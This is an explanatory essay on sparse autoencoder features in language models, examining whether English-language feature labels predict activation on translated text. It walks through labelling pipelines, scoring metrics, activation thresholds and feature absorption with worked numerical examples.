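# Do English labels for sparse autoencoder features hold in other languages?

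## How sparse autoencoder features get their English labels

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on a language model's internal activity to split that activity into parts a person can interpret. Each part, called a feature, is a unit of the SAE that becomes active on some pieces of text and stays at zero on the rest. Training does not produce descriptions of the features. To label a feature, someone has to look at the text that activates it, guess what the pieces have in common and write the guess down as a short phrase. Public collections now hold labels for millions of features. Researchers use them to find out which concepts are active while a model works, and to choose which features to strengthen or suppress to change its behaviour.

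The labels are in English, and the text they are based on is also mainly English, as far as its makers describe it. The models handle many other languages, so whether a label holds for the same content in Russian or Hindi needs testing. What a test can show depends on how the label was made.

### A model's activity and the SAE

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and sends that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which carries information from one token to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. In gemma-3-4b-pt, one of Google DeepMind's open Gemma models, it has 2,560 numbers and passes through 34 layers, according to *Language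 Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026). With one vector per token at each layer, a 20-token text produces 680 vectors, or about 1.7 million numbers.

Those numbers are hard to interpret one at a time. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) recount in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that earlier work tried this with neurons, the individual units of the network, and found that most of them respond in largely unrelated contexts. The usual explanation is superposition, a hypothesis that He, Shu and colleagues (2024) set out in four parts in *Llama Scope*: concepts correspond to directions in the space of vectors, a vector is the sum of the directions of the concepts present, only a few concepts are present at any moment, and there are more concepts than the vector has numbers. He and colleagues acknowledge published counterexamples but keep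 the hypothesis as a framework.

If it is roughly right, a network should be able to recover the directions, and this is the job of the SAE. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, an open collection of SAEs for Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 models, give the two equations that define one:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{enc}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{enc})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{dec}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{dec}$$

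The first equation is the encoder. The vector $\mathbf{x}$ contains the $n$ numbers the model uses to represent one token at one place in the network. The matrix $\mathbf{W}_{enc}$ has one row per feature, and $\mathbf{b}_{enc}$ has one number per feature. A feature's raw score is its row times $\mathbf{x}$, plus its number in $\mathbf{b}_{enc}$. The function $\sigma$ turns the raw scores into a list of activations, $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$, which has $M$ entries, where $M$ is much larger than $n$.

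The second equation is the decoder. Each column of $\mathbf{W}_{dec}$ is one feature's direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's activation, sums the results, and adds a constant vector $\mathbf{b}_{dec}$ to produce $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, a reconstruction of $\mathbf{x}$. Training brings $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ closer to $\mathbf{x}$ while penalising the number of activations above zero, so the SAE learns to reconstruct $\mathbf{x}$ using a small number of features from a very large set (the dictionary). Most activations are therefore zero, which is what "sparse" refers to. One SAE on layer 9 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B model has 131,072 features, of which about 121 are active on an average token.

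Whether a feature is active depends on a threshold inside $\sigma$. In Gemma Scope, each feature has its own threshold, $\theta_i$, which is learned in training along with the other parameters. If the raw score $z_i$ exceeds $\theta_i$, the activation equals $z_i$; otherwise it is zero. With a threshold of 4, a raw score of 5 gives an activation of 5, and a raw score of 3.9 gives 0. For Llama Scope, a set of 256 SAEs for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues kept only the K highest-scoring features on each token during training. Afterwards they replaced that rule with a threshold at which K features are active on average across the training text. Under both methods the threshold depends on the training text, so the make-up of that text affects when a feature fires, even before anyone writes a label.

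Every label has two limits. The rebuilt vector never matches the original exactly, and Qian and Scherrer point out that any analysis based on features misses the difference. A label also describes a unit of the SAE, which may not match a concept in the language model. Lieberum and colleagues therefore call the units "latents", though most of the literature says "features".

### From snippets of text to a label

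Paulo and colleagues describe the most thoroughly documented open labelling method, which comes from the research group EleutherAI. They first run 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a public collection of training text, through the model and the SAE in stretches of 256 tokens. For every feature, they record where it fired and how strongly.

This first step determines which features can get a usable label. For Gemma Scope SAEs with 131,000 features on Gemma 2 9B, an average of 30% of the features in a layer fired no more than 200 times over the 10 million tokens, split into stretches of 256, and 15% never fired. With stretches of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAEs, 5% never fired. When Paulo and colleagues kept the 256-token stretches but switched to a version of the Pile, another public corpus, which they considered closer to the SAEs' training text, only 1% never fired. How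 often a feature fires, and so how much evidence there is for its label, depends on the choice of text.

The next step is to choose examples. Many labels rest only on the top-activating examples, the snippets on which the feature's activation is highest. A person can read these and name the pattern (manual labelling), or a language model can do it (automatic labelling, also called auto-interpretation). Paulo and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 70B Instruct 40 snippets of 32 tokens for each feature, with the activating tokens emphasised and their strengths listed after each snippet, and asked it to describe the pattern. They put the cost at $200 for a million features. In a 2024 blog post about an earlier version, EleutherAI illustrated the format with three snippets in which double angle brackets surround "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", from which a reader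 can guess that the feature concerns idioms.

One feature that Paulo and colleagues use to illustrate the pipeline has these among its activating snippets:

- "will contractively return"
- "and a return of responsibility"
- "want to quickly circle back"
- "were forced to retreat"

From such snippets, the model wrote a label that begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and goes on to mention return, reversal and shifts of position or state. The label generalises beyond the four snippets, none of which is about a change of state in any broad sense. A more cautious labeller might have written only "going back".

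How far a label generalises depends on the text snippets used to write it. When Paulo and colleagues used only the top-activating examples, the labels were short and specific, and they described strong activations well but missed many of the weaker ones. Examples from the whole range of activation strengths gave labels that covered more cases, though some were too broad to mean much. EleutherAI had found the same in an earlier version of the work, with SAEs for GPT-2. Whether a person or a language model writes the label seems to matter less. In that earlier work, their labels were similar, although the person labelled only 35 features, against 350 for the models, and belonged to the team that built the pipeline.

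Most people see these labels on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the features of models such as GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. Its page for feature 20156 of the layer 9 SAE mentioned above shows two labels. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote "references to a dashboard interface or related components in code", and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote "dashboard". The second label implies that the feature activates on an English sentence about a car's dashboard, while the first implies that it doesn't. Neuronpedia shows no label for some features, such as feature 504 of a million-feature SAE on Gemma 2 2B.

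### Scoring a label

Labels can disagree, so their makers need a way to check them. EleutherAI treats a label as a classifier and asks whether a reader could use it to tell which texts activate the feature. In its example, a feature fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad because it covers every activating text but also many others. The label "stop after don't" is too narrow because it covers only activating texts and misses those with "won't".

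Detection is the simpler of the two common tests. EleutherAI's 2024 version used 50 texts on which the feature fires, five from each tenth of its range of activation strengths, and 20 random texts on which it does not. A language model received the label and a few of these texts at a time, and had to pick out the ones that activate the feature. Fuzzing tests whether the label identifies the right tokens. All the texts activate the feature and have tokens marked as activating it, but in some texts the wrong tokens are marked, and the scoring model has to identify the texts with correct marks. A label that names the right word but the wrong context can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection, so the two tests together give more information than either alone.

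The scores vary widely between features. In an unselected sample from Paulo and colleagues, the label "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence" scored 0.95 on detection and 0.88 on fuzzing. A label about verbs of necessity, ability and preparedness scored 0.63 and 0.59. Guessing would score about 0.5. To compare the scores with human judgement, they had people rate 81 labels against 700 snippets. The rank correlation with those ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection, so the scores agree fairly well with human ratings but are far from interchangeable with them.

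A label can get a high detection score even if it is much too broad, because the counterexamples are random texts that are easy to rule out. For example, a text about frozen food clearly doesn't fit a label about dashboards. EleutherAI concedes that such counterexamples are a weak test of precision. Detection also starts from texts that activated the feature, so it doesn't measure the miss rate, which is how often the feature fails to fire on texts that fit the label. EleutherAI tried something close to that measurement by asking a language model to write ten new texts that fit a label. For a significant fraction of 300 labels on a GPT-2 SAE, the new texts did not activate the feature.

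In *Gemma Scope 2*, the successor collection for Gemma 3 models, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) scored their labels with a variant of detection and found that features that fire rarely tend to get better scores. Like Paulo and colleagues, they scored labels on the same kind of text they had used for labelling. Scores from either pipeline therefore measure how well a label predicts activation on more text of the kind used for labelling.

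### How much of the text is English

Each label depends on two bodies of text. The SAE's training text shapes the features and their thresholds, and the labelling text supplies the examples. These are often different corpora from different organisations. For example, Google DeepMind trained the Gemma Scope SAEs on its own private data, while the snippets Neuronpedia shows for their features come from a public dataset.

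| Collection | Text | What its makers state about the mix |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (SAEs) | Same distribution as the pretraining text of Gemma 1 | "Predominantly English" |
| Gemma Scope 2 (SAEs) | Same distribution as the pretraining text of Gemma 3, plus chat data for instruction-tuned models | More multilingual data than in Gemma 2 |
| Llama Scope (SAEs) | SlimPajama, a public corpus | Proportions by source, such as web pages, code and books |
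| EleutherAI pipeline (labels) | 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2 | Similar to the pretraining text of Llama 1 |
| Neuronpedia pages for Gemma 2 (examples) | A version of the Pile without copyrighted text | Name of the corpus, number and length of the snippets |

None of these descriptions gives a percentage for English. For Gemma Scope, the description comes from *Gemma* (2024), in which the Gemma Team at Google DeepMind calls the pretraining text "primarily-English data from web documents, mathematics, and code." Gemma Scope analyzes the Gemma 2 models, and *Gemma 2* (2024) describes their training text as "primarily-English" too.

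*Data Mixture Inference* (2024), an outside study, estimates the mix of text used to build a model's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. It does this from the tokenizer's vocabulary, which carries traces of that text. For Gemma, the estimate is 45.7% English and 28.4% other languages, so English would make up about 62% of the text once code and the remaining categories are excluded. This is probably a poor guide to the text the SAEs were trained on, because Gemma took its tokenizer from Google's larger Gemini models, and developers can build a tokenizer on one mixture and train the model on another. The low English estimate also fits badly with the description "primarily-English".

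The SAEs themselves also provide indirect evidence. Lieberum and colleagues replaced the model's vectors with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how much worse the model then predicted the next token on several parts of the Pile. Predictions worsened least on a set of mathematics problems and most on Europarl, a multilingual corpus. They conjecture that the English-heavy training text is the cause. That seems plausible to me, but Europarl also differs from web text in subject and style, and they ran no test to separate these factors from language.

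Gemma Scope 2 starts from more multilingual text. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers increased the amount of multilingual data, added both single-language and parallel text, and corrected for the imbalance between languages, but the report does not give the resulting shares. For the instruction-tuned models, McDougall and colleagues then continued training the SAEs on chats, with user prompts from two public datasets and replies from the Gemma models.

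The samples used for labelling are much smaller than the SAEs' training data. The Neuronpedia page for the dashboard feature draws on 24,576 snippets of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens, whereas Google DeepMind trained each Gemma Scope SAE on at least 4 billion. A feature that fires once in a million tokens would have about three examples on such a page. Paulo and colleagues report that scores changed little whether the labelling text came from the SAE's own training corpus or another one. This suggests that the choice between broadly similar collections matters little, but the comparison did not test a change of language.

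The label about directional movement names a concept that every language can express, but the snippets quoted for it are all English. They don't show whether the feature also fires on words for "return" in other languages, such as German *zurückkehren* or Russian *вернуться*. If it does, they also don't show whether the idea of going back is still what triggers it.

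## What an English label predicts for another language, and how to score it

Labeling a feature "diseases" makes a claim about when it fires. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) define a strict version of this claim, in which the unit's activation is above zero on all the texts the label refers to and on no others. To test it, they use a finite set of texts in place of the label's full meaning. For "years between 2000 and 2003", a tester might run the four years, "pizza" and "$5.75" through the model and check whether the unit activates on the years and not on the other two texts.

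The label "diseases" doesn't specify whether the feature should also respond to Russian sentences about disease. Read narrowly, the label describes only the English snippets it came from, so no Russian test could refute it. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026), which tests automatic labels in English, Russian and Serbian, uses a broad reading. On that reading, the feature should respond to the content in any language or script. Anyone who uses labels to search multilingual text relies on the broad reading, whether or not the labeller intended it. Some labels can't be read this way. EleutherAI's example "Stop after don't" names English words, so it gives no prediction for Russian. Karne had a language model sort 5,238 labels and dropped 1,744 that were not purely about content, mostly because they described surface form such as script or particular words.

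### Three separate predictions

For a label that does name content, the broad reading yields these predictions about a second language:

- The feature fires on translations of the content it fires on in English.
- The feature stays silent on text in the second language that lacks the content.
- Strengthening or suppressing the feature changes the model's behaviour as it does in English.

Testing an English label on Russian text requires both sentences that fit the label and sentences that don't. If a feature labelled "diseases" fires on every Russian sentence, it will pass a test made up only of disease sentences, even though it is useless for finding them. A test with no disease sentences would pass a feature that never fires on Russian and so misses every mention of disease.

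Published checks sometimes don't test whether a feature is active when its concept is present. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, set out to show that each of its example features is active only when the concept is present, and that changing the feature has a relevant effect on the model. A feature could meet both conditions and still be inactive on most texts about the concept.

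Amplifying a feature can affect the model even on text where the feature doesn't fire, because a researcher amplifies it by adding its decoder direction to the model's vector, which bypasses the encoder. So amplification could make a model write about disease in Russian even if no Russian sentence ever activates the feature. Ablation sets a feature to zero, which changes nothing where it is already zero, so it can have its English effect only on Russian texts that activate the feature.

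Within English, too, how well a label predicts a feature's activation can differ from how well it predicts the feature's effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple description (its label scored 0.6 on detection). Across the features they tested, the fuzzing score correlated slightly negatively with a score for how well a description captured the effect of an intervention. Conversely, Huang and colleagues found that labels GPT-4 had written for neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL predicted firing to some extent, but they found no evidence that the neurons had the causal role the labels implied.

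### The four measures

All the measures start from whether a feature fires on a text. Let $a_i(s)$ be the activation of feature $i$ on text $s$. The features that fire on the text are then

$$F(s) = \{\, i : a_i(s) > 0 \,\}$$

The activation rate of a feature on a set of texts $T$ is the share of them on which it fires:

$$\mathrm{AR}_i(T) = \frac{|\{\, s \in T : i \in F(s) \,\}|}{|T|}$$

The miss rate and the false-fire rate are the same fraction applied to different texts. Let $T^{+}$ be texts on which the feature ought to fire, and $T^{-}$ texts without the labelled content:

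$$\mathrm{MR}_i = 1 - \mathrm{AR}_i(T^{+}) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{FF}_i = \mathrm{AR}_i(T^{-})$$

Overlap compares two texts, $s$ and $t$, across the whole dictionary:

$$J(s,t) = \frac{|F(s) \cap F(t)|}{|F(s) \cup F(t)|}$$

The overlap between two texts is the number of features active in both, divided by the number active in at least one. It runs from 0 (no shared features) to 1 (the same features). Two texts that each activate 20 features and share 10 have an overlap of 10/30, or 0.33, which is lower than many readers expect.

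Overlap doesn't show whether a particular label holds in another language. If a sentence and its translation share 12 features out of 30, the disease feature may be one of the 12 or one of the other 18. Features can also be useful in another language even when overlap is low. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) reports small overlaps between the top features for different languages, yet a classifier carried over from English reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, at most 1) of 0.888 on Russian. One likely reason is that a classifier can succeed with a few features that carry over, whereas overlap also counts those that don't.

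### One example through all the measures

Random texts test a label only weakly, as with detection scores, so the researcher has to choose test sentences deliberately. Huang and colleagues describe a unit that fires only on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", a sample of five random texts will include one about 0.5% of the time, and otherwise the label can score perfectly. A label that fails on Russian could score well for the same reason if almost all the scoring text were English.

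Suppose a researcher collects 100 English sentences, 40 of them about disease, and obtains an English paraphrase and a translation of each. In this invented example, a feature labelled "diseases" fires on 38 of the original sentences, including 32 of the 40 about disease and 6 of the other 60.

| Measure | Sentences counted | English original | English paraphrase | Second language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
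| Activation rate | All 100 | 38% | 37% | 25% |
| False-fire rate | The 60 not about disease | 6/60 = 10% | 6/60 = 10% | 3/60 = 5% |
| Miss rate | The 40 about disease | 8/40 = 20% | 9/40 = 22.5% | 18/40 = 45% |
| Miss rate | The 38 on which the feature fired in the English original | 0/38 = 0% | 4/38 = 10.5% | 14/38 = 36.8% |
| Miss rate | The 32 about disease on which it fired in the English original | 0/32 = 0% | 2/32 = 6.3% | 10/32 = 31.3% |

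Overlap can be computed for a single sentence. For example, an English sentence about a disease might activate 20 features. If its English paraphrase also activates 20, and 15 are shared, the overlap is 15 of 25 distinct features, or 0.60. If its translation activates 22 and shares 12 with the original, the overlap is 12 of 30, or 0.40.

The activation rate over all 100 sentences is the easiest figure to get, because nobody has to decide what a sentence is about. It drops from 38% to 25% in the second language, which suggests a problem. A rate of 38% in both languages would have been weak evidence that the label holds, since the feature could have fired on 38 quite different sentences in the second language.

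### Choosing the denominator

The table gives three miss rates for the second language, all from the same firings. Which one a researcher reports depends on the question.

Someone who knows only the label wants to know how often the feature will miss a text about disease in this language. The right measure is the share missed out of all 40 disease sentences, which is 45%. This figure includes the 8 sentences the feature already missed in English, so it doesn't separate a poor label from a language problem. Calculating it also requires someone to judge which sentences fit the label, which is harder when the label is vague, such as "access to resources".

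Someone studying the SAE may want to know whether the feature's English behaviour carries over. Of the 38 sentences on which it fired in English, it also fires on 36.8% in translation. This measure needs no judgement about content, so it scales to thousands of features. However, 6 of the 38 sentences are not about disease (perhaps they concern hospital budgets). The feature does not fire on 4 of those in translation, as the label predicts, but the measure counts them as misses.

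Karne's main measure has a denominator of this kind, and Karne checked 60 of the resulting misses by hand. The labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. In the rest, the feature had fired on the English sentence even though the concept was absent, so the label was already wrong in English. The 58% is a rough estimate, because it comes from 60 cases and a single judge who could see which script had failed, but it means that a large share of the misses weren't failures to recognise the labelled content.

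Keeping only the 32 sentences that are about disease and activated the feature in English removes both problems but leaves a smaller sample. It also changes the comparison with English. The second language's miss rate is 2 times the paraphrase's on the 40 sentences, 3.5 times on the 38 and 5 times on the 32. A claim that a feature misses content "five times as often as in English" can't be interpreted without knowing which sentences were used to calculate the miss rates.

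Choosing sentences because the feature fired on them in English also favours English. Some of those firings are marginal, and an English paraphrase is more likely to preserve them than a translation is, because it keeps the names and many of the words. Karne therefore treats the measured gap between languages as an upper bound. The study also counts a feature-sentence pair only if the feature fired on both the English original and a Russian paraphrase. This makes it more likely that the feature responds to meaning, but it excludes every feature that fires in English and never in Russian. That is the worst kind of failure for an English label, and the design can't show how common it is.

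Karne pooled 1,072 pairs from 287 features at layer 16 of Gemma-3-27B, an average of fewer than four sentences per feature. The resulting miss rate describes the labels as a group, and an individual label could be far better or worse.

The share of a feature's firings that are off the label depends on how common the topic is in the test text. In the invented example, the feature fires on 25 sentences in the second language, and 3 of them (12%) are not about disease. That share is low only because 40% of the test sentences are about disease. If 1% of ordinary text were about disease, 1,000 sentences would contain 10 on the topic. At the same rates, the feature would fire on 5 or 6 of those and on about 50 of the other 990 (still a 5% false-fire rate), so around 90% of its firings would be off the label. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* similarly argues that most of the time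 the feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues report that its strongest activations nearly all refer to the bridge, while weaker ones include other monuments and tourist attractions. Both can be true, since weak activations can far outnumber strong ones.

Papers also name these quantities differently. Huang and colleagues treat the label as the predictor, so their precision is the share of matching texts on which the unit fires, or one minus the miss rate. An author who treats the feature as a detector of what the label describes would call the same number recall. For 300 GPT-2 XL neurons with highly scored labels, tested only on English text, their precision was 0.64 and their recall 0.50. This means the neurons missed 36% of the texts that fitted their labels, and half of the texts on which they fired did not fit.

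### Controls for wording and chance

A translation changes the wording as well as the language. A feature that fires on "the outbreak infected hundreds" but misses the German version might also have missed the English paraphrase "hundreds of people fell ill". Testing the feature on English paraphrases shows how much it misses because of wording alone. In the example, wording accounts for 10.5 of the 36.8 points on the 38 sentences, and the remaining 26.3 are evidence about language.

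Misses within English are common enough to need this control. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested 2,061 features of a million-feature SAE for Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they showed a language model 15 snippets that activate it and asked for 10 new ones with the same properties. They defined sensitivity as the share of the new snippets that activate the feature. Of the 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new snippets, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer.

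Because the prompt contained no label, a bad label can't explain those misses. The new texts might have been bad imitations, so the researchers mixed 62 failed texts with genuine activating examples and had people rate them without knowing which was which. The raters called 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's known examples, against 83% of the genuine ones. Most of those misses therefore came from the feature failing to activate on suitable text. Labels also cause misses. In preliminary trials, adding automatic labels to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, which Tian and colleagues attributed to labels that were too general. A miss on a translation can come from the feature, the label or the change of language.

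The unrelated sentence is a control for chance firing. For each test sentence, the researcher picks another in the same language, of about the same length, on a different subject. Suppose that in the example the feature fires on 3 of 38 such sentences in the second language, a miss rate of 92%. The miss rate on translations, 36.8%, is then about a third of the way from the rate on reworded English (10.5%) to the rate on unrelated sentences. In Karne's data the features missed 77 to 96% of unrelated sentences, depending on the layer and the language, so they fired on 4 to 23%. At the upper end of that range, some of the apparent successes on translations would have happened with any sentence.

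Overlap needs the same baseline, because some features fire on almost any text. An unrelated sentence in the second language might activate 21 features and share 5 of the 20 in the English original, for an overlap of 5/36, or 0.14. The translation's 0.40 is meaningful only in comparison with that baseline. In preliminary notes from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) found that overlap between translations rises as the texts get longer. In matching English and French paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped more than the first ones, while the reverse was true in unrelated paragraphs. The researchers infer that the model builds up a fuller representation of meaning as it processes more text. If so, a test on isolated sentences will understate how much two languages share in longer documents.

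Poor translations can also produce false misses. Native speakers corrected 29.3% of the Serbian paraphrases that a language model had translated for Karne's test.

### From tokens to a sentence

An SAE gives each feature an activation on every token, but the formulas above use one number per sentence. That number can be the activation on the last token, or the mean or maximum over all tokens.

In "Malaria killed 400 people in the region last year.", a disease feature might fire on "Malaria" and be at zero by the full stop. It would then count as firing if scored by its maximum activation across the sentence, but not if scored by its activation on the last token. The maximum is closer to what a label describes, since labellers look at snippets in which the feature fires on any token. Huang and colleagues use it for texts of several tokens. Last-token scoring is stricter because it tests whether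 the content is still active after the model has processed the whole sentence. Word order can also affect it, since a German subordinate clause ends with its verb, where English might end with the name of the disease.

Taking the maximum also favors firing in languages that use more tokens, because each extra token is another chance to fire. Karne's sentences average about 20 words in every language, but 26 tokens in English and 45 in Serbian Cyrillic. If a feature had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a stray firing on each token, it would have at least one in 2.6% of the English sentences and 4.4% of the Serbian ones. The extra stray firings would raise the false-fire rate in the second language and hide some of its misses.

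Activations are never negative, so the mean is above zero whenever the maximum is. The two can give different results for whether a feature fires only if the researcher sets a cutoff above zero or averages the model's vectors before passing them to the SAE.

Karne compared the maximum, the mean and the last token on overlap. Overlap was close to 1 under the maximum and varied erratically from layer to layer under the mean. Only the last token cleanly separated matching sentences from their baselines, so the study uses it throughout. That is a good reason to use the last token for measuring overlap, but a weaker one for measuring miss rates, because a feature that fires strongly in the middle of a translated sentence but not on its last token counts as a miss.

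The cutoff at zero counts a feature as missing in translation even if its raw score only slipped from just above the threshold to just below it. In the middle of Gemma-3-27B, at layer 31, 11.6% of active features were within 10% of their threshold, and the median active feature was at 1.67 times its threshold. Most firings could therefore weaken somewhat before they vanish. Recording the raw scores alongside the counts would show how many misses fell just below the threshold.

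## Why a label that fits English examples can fail elsewhere

A feature labelled "diseases" can miss a Russian sentence about malaria for several reasons. The label may describe only part of what the feature responds to. The feature may respond too weakly to exceed its activation threshold, or a narrower feature may fire instead. The SAE may not capture the content at all. Researchers have demonstrated versions of each problem, but mostly on English text or without separating the languages.

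### A label describes the strongest activations in one corpus

The clearest evidence that an interpretation can depend on the choice of text comes from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), which predates SAEs for language models. The researchers ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The sentences came from four English-language sources: questions from the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text and a collection of online novels. BERT's final layer produces 768 numbers that summarise a sentence. The researchers treated each number as a neuron and, for a sample of neurons, read the ten sentences from each source that gave the highest values.

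On Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they described events and began with a date, such as an air battle on 15 September 1940. In the novels, they described a character taking something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Someone who saw only one source could have written a confident label, but each source would have led to a different label.

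Neuron 221 was not unusual, since the average neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across the four sources. Two people judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it held a neuron's top sentences, the top sentences for a random direction, or sentences drawn at random. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets for neurons and 27 of the 33 for random directions, but in only 4 of the 29 random draws. A clear pattern among top examples is therefore weak evidence that a unit stands for one concept.

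Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how sentences are arranged in BERT's space. Each source occupies its own region, distinct enough that a simple classifier could tell the sources apart, and similar sentences lie close together within a region. The sentences furthest along any direction in one source therefore tend to be neighbours and share a subject, whatever the direction means elsewhere. Some directions did keep a meaning across sources. In a single source, the frequency of a common token rose or fell steadily with a neuron's value for 23 to 30% of neuron-token pairs. It did so in all four sources for only 1.9% of pairs, though that is far more than chance would produce.

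Russian web text probably differs from English web text at least as much as novels differ from Quora questions, so top examples from a Russian corpus could suggest a different label for the same unit. Bolukbasi and colleagues did not test this. Their result may also be weaker for SAE features. A BERT neuron has a value on every sentence, so it has ten top sentences in any corpus, even an unrelated one. An SAE feature is zero on most text and may have no examples in an unrelated corpus. Repeating the experiment in two languages would also require translated text, because two separately collected corpora differ in subject as well as language.

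Labelling a feature from its top examples can also hide that it works in another language. Suppose 1,000 snippets activate a feature and 50 of them are Russian. The activations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 and a mean of 100 for English and 85 for Russian. If the labeller takes the 40 highest, the expected number of Russian snippets is about 0.3, compared with 2 if both languages had the same mean. The labeller will usually see only English snippets, even though the feature fires on all 50 Russian ones.

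A label based entirely on English examples therefore does not show whether the feature works well in Russian or never fires there. The selection of examples explains why a failure would not be apparent from the label, but not why the feature would fail to fire on a translation.

### A weaker response can become no response

One reason comes from the way SAEs keep their activations sparse. The training objective that Lieberum and colleagues used for Gemma Scope has two terms:

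$$\text{loss} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} (x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2 + \lambda N$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, summed over the vector's $n$ numbers. The second is $N$, the number of active features, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, so each active feature adds $\lambda$ to the total. Each feature's direction has length 1. If the directions did not overlap, activating a feature at strength $a$ would reduce the first term by $a^2$, so it would lower the total only if $a$ were greater than $\sqrt{\lambda}$. Real directions do overlap, and training sets each threshold separately, but this trade-off explains why the cutoff is well above zero.

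If a translation lowers a feature's raw score by a fraction $d$, a feature with raw score $z_i$ and threshold $\theta_i$ stays active only if

$$\frac{z_i}{\theta_i} > \frac{1}{1-d}$$

In layer 31 of Gemma-3-27B, Karne reports that the median active feature is at 1.67 times its threshold and that 11.6% of active features are within 10% of theirs. If every raw score fell by a quarter, all features below 1.33 times their threshold would become inactive. That would be between 11.6% and 50% of the active features, or about 27% by linear interpolation.

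| Fall in raw score | Features that go silent | Share of active features |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Below 1.11 times the threshold | About 12% |
| 25% | Below 1.33 times the threshold | Between 12% and 50%, perhaps 27% |
| 40% | Below 1.67 times the threshold | About half |

The median threshold in that dictionary is 339. At that threshold, a feature whose raw score fell by a quarter from 566 to 425 would still fire, but one whose score fell by a quarter from 441 to 331 would have an activation of zero. A count of misses would include only the second, though both scores fell by the same proportion.

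These numbers are an illustration, because no language lowers every score by the same proportion, and some features may respond more strongly in translation. Karne's figures also pool 80,578 firings at an average of 22.4 per text, or about 3,600 texts, which is the study's full set in English, Russian and both Serbian scripts. That pool excludes features that had already dropped below their threshold in Serbian, so it can't show how far scores fell.

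If the threshold is a major cause, features that barely fire on an English sentence should fail to fire on its translation much more often than features that fire strongly. Testing this requires knowing how far each feature exceeds its threshold in English and when it fails to fire in the other languages. Karne reports the margins to show that most firings are well above the threshold, but does not split them by language.

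Some SAEs have no fixed threshold. Those that Qian and Scherrer used for Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba, keep only the highest-scoring features on each token. A feature can then drop out because other features now score higher, even though its own score hasn't changed. Features that respond to a language or script could displace a topic feature this way.

### Narrower features can take over

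The fixed penalty for each active feature also favors SAEs that use one feature where two would describe the text better. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) distinguishes two results. The first is feature splitting, in which a broad feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. For example, "math" might split into "algebra" and "geometry". Splitting does little harm to a label if the narrower features are easy to find. One Gemma Scope SAE has separate features for tokens that start with "l" and with "L", and together they cover the letter.

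Feature absorption is harder to notice. A broad feature seems to cover a whole concept but doesn't activate on particular cases that a narrower feature covers instead. This happens when one concept implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S". Ideally, an SAE would activate both features on the word "short", but it is sparser to build the "starts with S" direction into the "short" feature and activate only that one.

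Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE recovered all four. They then changed the data so that feature 1 (present in 5% of inputs) occurred only with feature 0 (present in 25%). The SAE's unit for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the unit for feature 1 came to represent the sum of both. This change reduces the average number of active units per input for these two features from 0.30 to 0.25 without making the reconstruction worse.

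The same thing happens in real SAEs. In one for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, feature 6510 fires on tokens that start with "S" and would easily get that label. On "short", however, feature 1085 fires instead. Its "starts with S" component is only about a fifth as large as feature 6510's, but its activation is about five times as high, so it adds roughly the same amount of that direction. Ablating feature 1085 greatly reduced the model's tendency to name the right first letter. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the feature before ablating it, the effect disappeared. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs.

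Russian disease words are also disease words, so the condition for absorption holds across languages too. An SAE could learn a feature for Russian medical vocabulary that includes the general "diseases" direction. The feature labelled "diseases" would then fire on English text but not on Russian text, even though the model still used the information in both. A search for that label would miss the Russian sentences, and suppressing the feature would not change the model's behaviour on Russian text.

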